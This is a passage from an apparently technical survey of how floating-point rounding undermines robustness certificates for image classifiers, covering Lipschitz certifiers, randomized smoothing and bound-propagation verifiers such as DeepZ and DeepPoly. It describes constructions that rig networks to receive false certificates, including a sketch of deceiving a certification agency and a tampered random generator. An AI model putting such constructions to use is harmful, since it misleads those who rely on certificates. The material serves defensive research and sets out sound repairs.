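Murray isolates that remaining problem by attacking Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors. It certifies x when the margin at x exceeds L·ε for every competing class, where L is the product of the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a vector. A real input rarely meets the worst case in every layer at once, so the margin usually falls by much less than L·ε over the region, leaving slack that might absorb rounding.

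Let K be the largest rate at which the margin actually changes near x, so K ≤ L. If x only just passes the check, the smallest real-arithmetic margin in the region is at least (L − K)ε. A rounding error E in the computed margin cannot change the answer if it is smaller than this slack. But the slack shrinks to zero with the radius ε while the rounding error does not, so the slack no longer covers the error once ε is below E/(L − K).

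The two-input classifier from earlier has L = 2. Where x₁ is less than x₂, its margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, which changes at a rate of at most √2, so the slack is (2 − √2)ε, or about 0.59ε. At ε = 0.3 the slack is 0.18, far more than any float32 rounding error in so small a network. At ε = 10^-8 it is 6 × 10^-9, which is less than the 1.5 × 10^-8 error that a single float32 addition can introduce when its result is just above 0.25.

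Murray looked for such cases in three networks from Tobler and colleagues, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search starts from a test image and uses DeepFool, a standard attack, to find a nearby image that the network classifies differently. It then moves along the line between the two images until it finds a certified point whose certified region crosses the decision boundary. From there, it pushes the point outwards as far as it stays certified.

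The search found 30 false certificates per network in each of float16, float32 and float64. For each one, Murray confirmed in exact arithmetic that the two inputs were within the certified radius, that the certifier's check held, and that the executed network assigned them different classes. So even a loose certifier that computes exactly can issue a false certificate for an ordinary trained network, including one that runs in float64.

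In float32, though, the radii were only about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. The certified points are also artificial inputs placed next to the boundary, not test images. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image differ by 1/255 (about 0.004), nearly 2,000 times the largest of these radii. A region that small around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so these counterexamples cannot occur among images stored in the usual way.

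To test more realistic conditions, Murray ran a second search from every certified test image at the usual radii for these networks (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). The MNIST radius is large enough for every pixel to change by two brightness levels. The attack followed the gradient for 200 steps, with five restarts, and rounded each candidate to a valid 8-bit image inside the region. It found no false certificates, which supports the idea that slack covers rounding in naturally trained networks. Murray notes that the search could have missed some.

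### Magnifying the rounding without changing the bound

An attacker who controls the weights and biases can make the rounding error large enough to exceed the slack at ordinary radii. Murray does this by adding a large number B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and choosing the output biases to cancel it. If the last hidden layer would otherwise pass on a vector a, it now passes on a + B, and the output layer computes

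W(a + B) − WB,

which in real arithmetic equals Wa. The large bias also keeps the ReLUs in that layer active at all times. The change leaves the Lipschitz constant alone, because L depends only on the weights and a bias shifts all inputs by the same amount.

The float32 program, however, has to store a + B before it cancels B. Murray uses B = 10^6 for MNIST, 3 × 10^6 for Fashion MNIST and 4 × 10^6 for CIFAR-10. Float32 numbers near 10^6 are 1/16 apart, and those near 3 or 4 million are 1/4 apart. The program therefore rounds every value in the layer to a multiple of 1/16 or 1/4, and makes further errors when it adds the large products in the output layer. The program is a milder version of the classifier that added and subtracted 2^24.

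The networks' accuracy hardly changed, but the same search over 8-bit images now found false certificates at the usual radii. Each test set has 10,000 images.

| Data set | Radius | Added bias B | Gap between float32 numbers near B | Test images with a refuted certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10^6 | 1/16 | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 × 10^6 | 1/4 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 × 10^6 | 1/4 | 370 |

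These counts come from an incomplete search, so the true numbers may be higher. The certified inputs are ordinary test images, and the adversarial ones are valid 8-bit images. An exact certifier would have protected against Zombori and colleagues' backdoor, but it doesn't help here because these certificates are false only for the float32 program.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a bias of a million. But a safety margin is not enough when people rely on a certificate instead of trusting the network's supplier, because the supplier may have chosen the weights and biases to defeat the certifier.

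A user also can't easily check whether there is enough slack in a particular case. The certifier compares the margin with L·ε, which gives no information about K, the rate at which the margin actually changes. If the certifier had a proven value for K, it could use it instead of L and certify a larger radius, but that would remove the slack. A certifier can, however, compute a bound on the rounding error E from the weights, biases and number format, and subtract that bound from the margin before the comparison. Murray's certifier does this and rejects all the false certificates described here.

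## Why does rounding break randomized smoothing, and how is it repaired?

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks than the methods discussed so far because it uses only the network's predictions, not its weights. The network's own rounding errors do not invalidate its certificates, since the theorem behind the method holds for any function, including a program that rounds. The problem arises when a program adds random noise to an image in floating point, because the low-order bits of the result depend on the original image. Voráček and Hein built classifiers that use those bits to obtain certificates that are wrong by a wide margin, and then designed a way of sampling the noise that removes the problem.

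### From noisy copies to a radius

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced randomized smoothing, deriving its guarantees from differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. The certified radius in general use comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. At an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is added to every value in x.

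Nobody can calculate those frequencies exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates them. In the usual setup, it classifies 100 noisy copies of x and takes the most common class as its candidate, A. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for A. A standard confidence interval for proportions, the Clopper–Pearson interval, converts the count into a lower bound p on the true probability of A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If p is greater than 1/2, the certified Euclidean radius is

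R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Otherwise the certifier abstains. The more general formula is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The simpler one sets q = 1 − p.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A. The lower bound p is then about 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies vote for A, p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9, or 3.8σ.

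The formula comes from the worst case when x moves a distance d to a new point x′. The noisy copies of x and x′ follow normal distributions with the same spread but different centres. These distributions overlap, so the votes at x limit how different the votes at x′ can be. The worst case is the base classifier that loses the most votes for A in the move. Points further in the direction of the move become relatively more likely, so this classifier answers A on the near side of a plane perpendicular to the move and B on the far side. For A to have a probability of 0.897 at x, the plane must lie 1.265σ ahead of x. It is then only 1.265σ − d ahead of x′, so A's probability there is Φ(1.265 − d/σ). This falls to 1/2 when d = 1.265σ, which is the certified radius.

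Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to prove that no other base classifier does worse. They also prove that the votes alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the base classifier might be this worst one.

The proof works for any base classifier, but it requires the normal distributions around x and x′ to have, at every point, the density ratio given by the formula for a shifted normal distribution. This ratio is never zero or infinite, so every possible noisy copy of x is also a possible noisy copy of x′. Without that property, a classifier could answer A on the points that occur only as noisy copies of x, and B everywhere else. It would get a unanimous vote at x, but that vote would give no information about x′.

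### A classifier that detects the starting point

Floating-point addition breaks this property. In the earlier number system with three significant bits, 0.1875 can be a noisy copy of 0 but not of 1. Adding noise of 0.1875 to 0 produces it exactly, but producing it from 1 would require noise of −0.8125, which the system cannot represent. The nearest available noise values, −0.75 and −0.875, give 0.25 and 0.125.

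A program can check whether a value is a possible noisy copy of 1 without knowing the noise. It subtracts 1 from the value, adds 1 back, and compares the result with the original. For 0.1875, the subtraction rounds to −0.75 and adding 1 gives 0.25, which doesn't match. For 0.125, which is a possible noisy copy of 1, both steps are exact and the result matches.

Voráček and Hein use this check as a base classifier with a single input z. For a fixed number a, it answers 1 if (z − a) + a equals z in floating point, and 0 otherwise. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, practically all of the 100,000 noisy copies of a pass the check, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier therefore answers 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0, which is 0.82 away. The certified radius at 210/255 is 1.26 with a simple, conservative confidence bound and 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound, so both radii wrongly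 include 0. Sampling error cannot explain this, because a split of 46 to 54 over 100,000 votes is about 25 standard errors from a tie. Sampling error may explain the successful attacks on smoothing that Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) reported in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, which Voráček and Hein could not reproduce.

For images, the base classifier applies the check to every value and answers 1 only if all of them pass. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 1 and a equal to the image itself, smoothing this classifier gives a certified radius of 3.81. Voráček and Hein then raised 512 randomly chosen values of each test image by 1/255, which moves the image by less than 0.09. At most about 20% of the noisy copies of the changed image passed, so the smoothed classifier's answer changed at less than 1/40 of the certified radius.

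They also combined these checks into one classifier that gets perfect certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. It compares a noisy input with every stored test image and returns the class of the image that passes the check. If none passes, it chooses the class by whether the first value of the input is above 127/255. Standard smoothing with σ = 1 certifies all 1,000 images at radius 3. But for every image, a perturbation of length 0.97 changes the predicted class. The perturbation moves the first value by 240/255 and lowers all the others by 1/255. The small changes make the check fail, and the large one then determines the prediction. Most of the perturbed inputs are not valid images, since the first value usually leaves the range from 0 to 1, but the certificate is supposed to hold for every point in the ball.

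The check needs only linear layers and ReLUs, so an ordinary network architecture can contain it. Voráček and Hein sketch how a company could use it to deceive a certification agency that tests on a known or leaked set of images. The company would submit a network that behaves normally and switches to the rigged classifier only where that classifier's vote is lopsided, which happens only near the stored images. The network would then show excellent certified robustness on the test set.

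These classifiers were constructed deliberately, and they work only if the whole calculation uses one precision, because converting between float32 and float64 destroys the pattern in the low bits. But the information they use is also present in ordinary smoothing, and it accumulates over the values of an image. For each brightness level, Voráček and Hein searched the levels at most 2/255 away for the one whose noisy copies differed most from those of the original. With σ = 1 and a brightness of at least 5/255, they could always find a level for which less than 99% of the original level's noisy copies could also have come from the other level.

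If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are that bright, the chance that a whole noisy copy could have come from the neighbouring image is at most 0.99^1,536, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so 100,000 copies would probably include none. Without some assumption about the base classifier, the votes at one image therefore carry almost no information about the votes at the other.

### Other assumptions about the software

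The overlap between the noisy copies of x and x′ is the assumption that these classifiers violate. Smoothing software relies on several others.

The base classifier must classify each noisy copy independently of earlier ones. Otherwise, a classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards could obtain any certificate its designer wanted.

The noise must also come from an exact normal distribution. Standard libraries generate it with methods such as the Ziggurat algorithm, which turn uniform random numbers into normal ones. These methods are exact in real arithmetic, but the libraries run them in floating point, so the resulting distribution is slightly off, and nobody has bounded the error. Voráček and Hein have no attack that exploits this and think one would be harder to build. There is a precedent in differential privacy, where Mironov showed in 2012 that the low-order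 bits from standard samplers for the Laplace distribution could break the privacy guarantee.

Randomized smoothing also assumes that its noise is truly random. Computers normally use deterministic generators, for which a statement such as "wrong at most 0.1% of the time" has no strict meaning. Voráček and Hein suggest requiring a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that common machine-learning libraries do not use one by default. NumPy uses PCG64, and PyTorch uses Philox, which is based on a cipher that its designers weakened to make it fast. The paper also shows that an attacker who changes one bit in every 64 of the generator's output can make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered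 generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute. This attack does not involve rounding, but like rounding, it makes the program's noise differ from the noise the theorem assumes.

### Partial repairs

One possible repair, which fails for the deep networks used with smoothing, is to treat the rounding error as a small adversarial perturbation of each noisy copy. A vote for A would then count only if no perturbation of that size, about 10⁻⁸ per value in float32, could change the network's prediction. The available bounds on these networks' sensitivity, which are products of the layers' Lipschitz constants, lie between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. They are far too loose to rule out a changed prediction even for perturbations this small.

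Rounding each noisy copy to a coarse grid before classifying it works better. With a grid spacing of about 10⁻², an error of 10⁻⁸ can change a rounded value only if the value was extremely close to the midpoint between two grid points, which happens for about one value in a million. The probability that the error cannot change any of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is 0.997, but it is only 0.86 for an ImageNet image, which is usually cropped to 150,528 values for smoothing. The certifier would have to count the remaining 14% of ImageNet copies as votes against A, so even a network that classified every copy as A could not get a radius above 1.08σ. In float16, where errors are around 10⁻⁴, almost every copy would have at least one value that could change. The noise would also still come from a sampler with unknown errors.

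### Sampling the rounded noise directly

Voráček and Hein keep the coarse grid but never generate the real-valued noise. Their four-step procedure is for inputs that are already whole numbers, such as 8-bit images.

1. Keep each input value as an integer from 0 to 255, and place a rounding step in front of the network that moves each noisy value to the nearest integer in a fixed range, from −k to k + 255. The network together with the rounding step is the new base classifier.
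2. Once, before certifying anything, use arbitrary-precision arithmetic to calculate the probability that normal noise rounds to each integer. Store the running totals of these probabilities, multiplied by 2^64, in a table.
3. For each value of each copy, draw a uniform random 64-bit integer and use the table to find the noise it corresponds to. If the draw hits a table entry exactly, so that the rounding of the entry might matter, count the whole copy as a vote against A.
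4. Add the noise to the input value in integer arithmetic, cut the result off at the ends of the range, and pass it to the network. Count the votes and compute the radius as before.

For σ = 0.5 (127.5 brightness levels), the noise value 0 has a probability of about 0.0031, so about 0.31% of the 64-bit integers map to it.

The procedure is sound because the theorem holds for every base classifier, including one that first rounds its input to integers. The certificate for this rounding classifier is therefore valid in exact arithmetic. The network after the rounding step receives integers, so the distribution of its votes depends only on the probability of each integer. The integer m occurs when x plus the noise falls between m − ½ and m + ½, and its probability is the area between those bounds under the normal curve centred at x. Sampling m with these probabilities gives the same distribution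 of votes as adding real-valued noise and rounding.

Because x is an integer, the area belonging to m around x is the same as the area belonging to m − x around 0. One table for noise centred at 0 therefore serves every input, and adding x is exact because it involves only integers. Moving from x to x′ changes the probabilities of the integers as the theorem describes, and every integer in the range remains possible. The classifier no longer receives low-order bits that it could use to work out the starting point. After step 4, the program may convert the integers to float32 and round in every layer. These operations count as part of the base classifier because their result depends only on the integers the program received.

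With the table's 64-bit precision, the probability that no draw is ambiguous is above 0.999996, even for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet-sized image. Any ambiguous draws would only lower the radius, because they count as votes against A.

For the one-input classifier, the procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6 around 210/255, which excludes the counterexample at distance 0.82. For the classifier that stores test images, the perturbation of length 0.97 now falls outside the certified balls.

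The sound procedure still depends on the random number generator. Voráček and Hein assume only a source of fair coin tosses, but their experiments use PyTorch's random integers as that source, and a tampered generator would defeat the sound procedure too. The published algorithm also does not specify directed rounding for the last step, the calculation of σΦ⁻¹(p), so the radius may be slightly too large. Rounding that calculation down, as for linear classifiers, would fix this with little extra computation.

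Inputs that are not whole numbers do not share one table. One option is to calculate a separate table for each input value, which is slow. The other is to round the input to a nearby grid point, certify that point, and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. For 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1000, the distance is at most √3,072/2,000, or about 0.028. (Voráček and Hein print 0.055, twice what their formula gives.) The input and the rounding step should also use the same grid. Rounding to multiples of 1/256 rather than 1/255 would make the table about 256 times longer.

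### What soundness costs

Voráček and Hein compared the two procedures on networks that Salman and colleagues had trained for smoothing. The procedures correctly classified and certified nearly identical shares of 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using a 110-layer network and 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

| Noise level σ | Radius | Standard procedure | Sound procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
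| 0.25 | 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 11.0% | 11.2% |

In two further CIFAR-10 comparisons with 10,000 copies per image, the largest difference was one percentage point, in favour of the sound procedure. Random sampling would produce differences of this size in both directions, so the results suggest that the standard procedure had not been inflating the radii of these ordinary networks. Voráček and Hein caution that the lack of a counterexample does not prove the standard procedure correct, and no test on ordinary networks could rule out a rigged network that receives inflated radii.

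The running time depends on whether the certifier draws new noise for each image.

| Data set and copies per image | Standard | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Calculating the table takes another four to six minutes, but only once. Each certificate remains valid when the noise is reused, although errors on different images are no longer independent. That is acceptable for a benchmark, where the images are fixed before anyone draws the noise. It is riskier for a service that certifies images as they arrive, because the confidence bound does not hold for an image that someone chose after seeing the stored noise. Such a service may have to draw new noise for each image, which for ImageNet takes about 15 times as long as standard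 smoothing.

Other work could reduce that computation, because the sound procedure changes only how the certifier draws the noise. For example, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a rule for choosing how many noisy copies to draw as the votes come in, and the same rule should work with integer noise.

### Discrete noise and integer-only networks

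Another way to avoid floating-point noise is to define the noise on the integers from the start. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) does this for devices without floating-point hardware. Its noise follows the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer h a probability proportional to exp(−h²/2σ²). This differs slightly from rounded normal noise, whose probabilities are areas under the normal curve rather than heights. The network uses 8-bit integers throughout, and a table lookup replaces Φ⁻¹.

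The main benefit is speed. On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 55.8 seconds, compared with 194.4 seconds for a floating-point network with ordinary smoothing. For Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, the times were 29.5 and 159.9 seconds. Certified accuracy was similar, with small losses in a few cases.

Integer noise added to an integer image reaches the same set of points from any starting image, so the rounding pattern that Voráček and Hein exploited does not exist here. Lin and colleagues compute the radius by replacing the normal distribution in the formula with the discrete one, but Voráček and Hein object that the proof for this radius contains a false step. The proof assumes that each boundary has exactly the probability used to compute it. This can fail because the inverse of a discrete distribution function moves in jumps, so different probabilities can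 give the same boundary.

A normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so a single formula covers every perturbation. Noise on a grid of integers does not have this symmetry. For example, its possible positions are 1 apart along a single pixel's axis but 1/√2 apart along a diagonal of two pixels. This objection leaves the radius unproven but does not show that it is false, and Voráček and Hein do not give a counterexample.

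Lin and colleagues decided against rounding ordinary normal noise, partly because they thought the effect of the rounding would be too hard to calculate precisely. The sound procedure avoids this difficulty by treating the rounding as part of the classifier, so the original theorem applies unchanged. Proven certificates for discrete noise exist for other kinds of attack. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) cites a tight certificate by Lee and colleagues for discrete data, but it bounds the number of input values the attacker changes, not the Euclidean distance.

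### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the original formulation. *Position* (2025), a paper on how far certified robustness provides security; *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of network; and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) all define the certificate using continuous Gaussian noise, with no rounding step before the classifier. The accompanying code could use a safer sampler than the one in the formula, but a reader cannot assume that the published radii are sound for the programs that produced them.

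In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with an analytic calculation and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The integer sampler does not carry over directly to methods that don't rely on large numbers of noisy images, so they would need their own rounding analysis.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some of the noisy copies before the vote. It shows that using the share of votes among the remaining copies in the standard formula can give a false radius even in exact arithmetic. To guard against rounding error, Khilji et al. check some of their counterexamples with exact fractions and outward-rounded intervals. Their certification algorithm still draws ordinary Gaussian samples, however,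 and they state in an appendix, citing Voráček and Hein, that they do not claim soundness against an adversary who exploits floating-point arithmetic.

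## How do bound-propagation methods allow for rounding?

Unlike randomized smoothing, bound propagation follows every operation in the network, so it can allow for rounding at each step by slightly widening the bounds. The extra width may cover rounding errors in the verifier alone or in the network as well. Published accounts differ on which of these the two best-known methods, DeepZ and DeepPoly, achieve.

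### Intervals rounded outward

In the plain ranges used earlier for the two-input classifier, the lower bound of a weighted sum uses the smallest value of every input with a positive weight and the largest value of every input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the opposite. If the sum lies between l and u, the neuron's output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

The earlier number system with three significant bits shows how rounding can spoil this calculation. Near 1 its numbers include 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and from 4 to 7 it has only whole numbers. Take a network with two neurons,

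h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 0.125),

where class A scores h₁ and class B scores h₂. Let x₁ range from 4 to 5 and x₂ from 0.625 to 0.75. Both neurons stay active, so the exact margin of A over B is x₁ − 4.125. The network answers A at x₁ = 5 and B at x₁ = 4, so the claim that it always answers A is false.

A verifier that rounds to nearest proves the claim anyway. To find a lower bound for the first neuron, it adds 4 + 0.625 = 4.625, rounds the sum to 5, and subtracts 4 to get 1. The second neuron is at most 0.875, so the margin appears to be at least 0.125. With directed rounding, 4.625 rounds down to 4, so the lower bound is 0 and the verifier cannot prove the claim.

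| Quantity | Exact range | Bounds rounded to nearest | Bounds rounded outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − 4 | 0.625 to 1.75 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₂ + 0.125 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| Margin of A over B | −0.125 to 0.875 | 0.125 to 1.25 | −0.875 to 1.25 |

The bounds rounded to nearest correctly describe a three-bit program that adds from left to right. That program also computes 1 for the first neuron when x₁ = 4, and it outputs A for every input in the box. If the terms are reordered, the program computes (4 − 4) + 0.625 = 0.625 and outputs B.

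The outward-rounded bounds contain both the exact values and the results of any program that uses the same format and order of operations as the verifier. If a program adds two numbers within the verifier's bounds, its rounded sum is at least the rounded-down sum of the lower bounds and at most the rounded-up sum of the upper bounds, whatever rounding rule the program uses.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

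For the two-input classifier with ε = 0.3, plain intervals gave a lower bound of −0.45 on the margin, although the true minimum is 0.15. DeepZ and DeepPoly get closer by tracking some of the dependencies between neurons.

DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced, uses zonotopes. It writes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The inputs of the classifier become x₁ = 1 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.3e₂. The sums feeding the two ReLUs are then

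s₁ = 1.5 + 0.3e₁ + 0.3e₂ and s₂ = 0.5 + 0.3e₁ − 0.3e₂.

The first ReLU is always active, so its output equals its input. The second has an input between −0.1 and 1.1, so its output is not a linear function of s₂. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l), here 11/12, and uses a new symbol e₃ for the position between the lines. This pair encloses the smallest area of all the parallel pairs that contain the ReLU. When DeepZ subtracts the two scores, most of the e₁ terms cancel, and the margin is at least 0.1, which is enough to certify the input.

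DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with a plain interval. To bound a quantity, it substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For the classifier, the upper bound on the second neuron is (11/12)(s₂ + 0.1). Substituting it into the margin gives

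margin ≥ x₁/12 + 23x₂/12 − 0.3417,

which is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it again equals 0.1.

The methods differ in their lower bounds for a ReLU that can switch on or off. DeepPoly uses either 0 or the ReLU's input, whichever gives the region with the smaller area, and a zonotope can't represent either region exactly. Keeping both lower bounds would be tighter, but the number of combinations could double with each such neuron during substitution.

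### Where the rounding terms enter

Neither calculation is safe in floating point as written. The slope 11/12 has no exact binary representation and rounds to 0.875 in the three-bit system. At s₂ = 1.1, the supposed upper bound 0.875(s₂ + 0.1) is then 1.05, but the ReLU outputs 1.1.

Both tools replace each coefficient with an interval whose ends they round outward. The slope becomes the interval from 0.875 to 1, which contains 11/12. This accounts for rounding in the verifier's own calculation. Accounting for the network's rounding as well requires another step, which both papers adopt from a method that Miné published in 2004 for finding run-time errors in floating-point programs.

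Miné replaces each floating-point operation with a real-number expression that has interval coefficients. For an addition in float32, the computed sum of a and b lies in

[1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³]·a + [1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³]·b + [−m, m],

where m is the smallest positive float32 number. The relative error 2⁻²³ is twice the unit roundoff, which is large enough for any rounding mode. The expression contains only real numbers, so an analyser can rearrange and cancel its terms with ordinary algebra, and the rounding errors stay in the result as extra width.

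For the classifier that adds 2^24 and then subtracts it, ordinary algebra cancels the two large numbers and leaves a margin of at least 0.1, although the float32 program misclassifies an input in the box. With Miné's terms, each addition of 2^24 contributes an error of up to 2^24 × 2⁻²³ = 2, so the lower bound on the margin becomes negative and the verifier doesn't issue the false certificate.

In DeepZ, Singh and colleagues round the interval coefficients outward and add Miné's error values to account for different rounding modes and the non-associativity of floating-point addition. For a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, they also round the slope and offset of its linear approximation both up and down.

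When DeepPoly substitutes a neuron's bound, it chooses the lower or upper bound by the sign of the neuron's coefficient. If rounding has produced a coefficient interval that contains zero, the sign is unknown, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's plain interval instead. This is sound but loses the dependency on earlier neurons. DeepPoly also loses this dependency in some cases with sigmoid and tanh. Limited precision can make a line meant to lie above the curve cross it, which Singh and colleagues say happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects these cases and again uses a plain interval.

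### Which network do the bounds describe?

Murray lists DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for the network's floating-point execution. Szász and colleagues say that such tools bound only the output of the real-arithmetic network. The original papers support Murray on what the tools were meant to do but leave out conditions on which the guarantee depends.

The DeepZ paper claims soundness for the floating-point operations that neural networks use. The DeepPoly paper interprets its bounds as sets of floating-point vectors. It also criticises two earlier verifiers, Reluplex and Fast-Lin, as unsound for floating-point arithmetic. However, its soundness theorems are for real arithmetic, and it gives the floating-point versions of its rules without separate proofs. For those versions, it mentions outward rounding and cites Miné for the interval operations, but does not write out his error terms.

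The omission matters because a method that cancels terms can be unsound even with outward rounding. In the three-bit example, x₂ cancels from the margin, leaving x₁ − 4.125. The upper bound is 0.875, or 1 after outward rounding of the constant. But the left-to-right program computes a margin of 1.25 at the input (5, 0.625), because 5.625 rounds to 6. The bound on the margin of B over A is therefore wrong for this program, even though the verifier used the same format. Adding Miné's terms corrects the bound. The released software appears to include them, since Murray describes rounding-error terms for every product in the GPU version of DeepPoly.

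The error terms must also match the format in which the network runs. If a verifier uses float64 error terms for a float32 network, they are about 500 million times too small. For example, it would bound 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 within a tiny interval around 1, while the float32 program returns 0. Szász and colleagues ran both tools in float64, and both missed a backdoor that is active only in float32.

Soundness also depends on the order of addition. The DeepPoly paper defines a neuron as a sum but doesn't specify the order in which the program adds the terms. Suppose a float32 neuron adds nine ones and 2^24. A verifier that starts with the ones gets a lower bound above 2^24, even with Miné's error terms. A program that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to rounding and returns exactly 2^24, which is below that bound. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods, with or without the error terms, can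 fail in this way when the order is unknown.

| Verifier's method | Real-arithmetic network | Execution in the verifier's format and order | Execution in lower precision, same order | Execution in another order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals rounded to nearest | Not covered | Covered, if the program also rounds to nearest | Not covered | Not covered |
| Intervals rounded outward | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered in general |
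| Zonotopes or linear bounds, outward rounding only | Covered | Not covered in general | Not covered | Not covered in general |
| Zonotopes or linear bounds, with error terms for the network's format | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered in general |

Murray's description is therefore correct when the error terms match the deployed format and the verifier follows the program's order of addition. If the deployed format has lower precision than the verifier assumes, or the order of addition can vary, only the weaker guarantee about the real-arithmetic network holds. The tools do not take the order as an input, so a user who doesn't know it should assume the weaker guarantee.

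### Cost, and the tools that skip it

Neither original paper measures the effect of the rounding terms separately. The closest comparison is between DeepZ and Fast-Lin, which ignores rounding but in theory has the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks. Singh and colleagues ran both on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, using one processor thread and six perturbation sizes from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepZ certified the same share of images as Fast-Lin, so the rounding terms caused no visible loss of precision in this test. DeepZ was also up to 2.5 times faster, but this probably reflects differences between the implementations more than rounding, since interval coefficients need more arithmetic than plain numbers.

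The DeepZ paper reports that the tool certified 97% of the tested images on a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, for ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds per image. The experiments on convolutional networks used a 14-core processor with 512 GB of memory. DeepPoly was both faster and more precise than DeepZ on the 610-neuron network. DeepPoly's slowest step is backward substitution, whose running time for one neuron grows with the number of layers and the square of the layer width.

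These figures are of little use for judging float32, where each error term is about 500 million times larger than in float64. Murray found that the GPU version of DeepPoly lost most of its certificates on several networks in float32.

The verifier PyRAT uses interval arithmetic with directed rounding. Murray cites it as an established remedy for rounding in the verifier's own calculations, but omits it from his list of tools that are sound for the network's execution. PyRAT's guarantee therefore probably applies to the network computed in real arithmetic, as Szász and colleagues say of the guarantees of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

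Many widely used verifiers do not model rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as examples, and says that they also assume real arithmetic in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues, however, count the CROWN family among the methods that bound the real-arithmetic output correctly. Both Murray and Szász and colleagues agree that a certificate from these tools does not cover the network's rounding. The rounding protection in DeepZ and DeepPoly does not extend to the optimisation solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly add to them.

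### Does floating point limit provable robustness?

On CIFAR-10, the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy, compared with over 99% for networks without guarantees. One possible explanation is that networks simple enough for interval analysis can't represent accurate classifiers. Earlier work ruled this out for real arithmetic by proving that, for any continuous function, some network has interval bounds arbitrarily close to the function's true range on every box. That proof does not carry over to floating point, because rounding and overflow break the networks it constructs.

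*Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a floating-point version that is stronger in one respect, because its bounds are exact. For any function f on inputs between −1 and 1, with its values rounded to the chosen format, there is a floating-point network for which interval analysis returns exactly the smallest and largest rounded value of f on every box of inputs. The theorem covers all the usual formats from float16 upwards, and ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions if the software rounds them correctly. Exact bounds are possible because a format has only finitely many inputs. In real arithmetic, they are impossible even for some simple functions.

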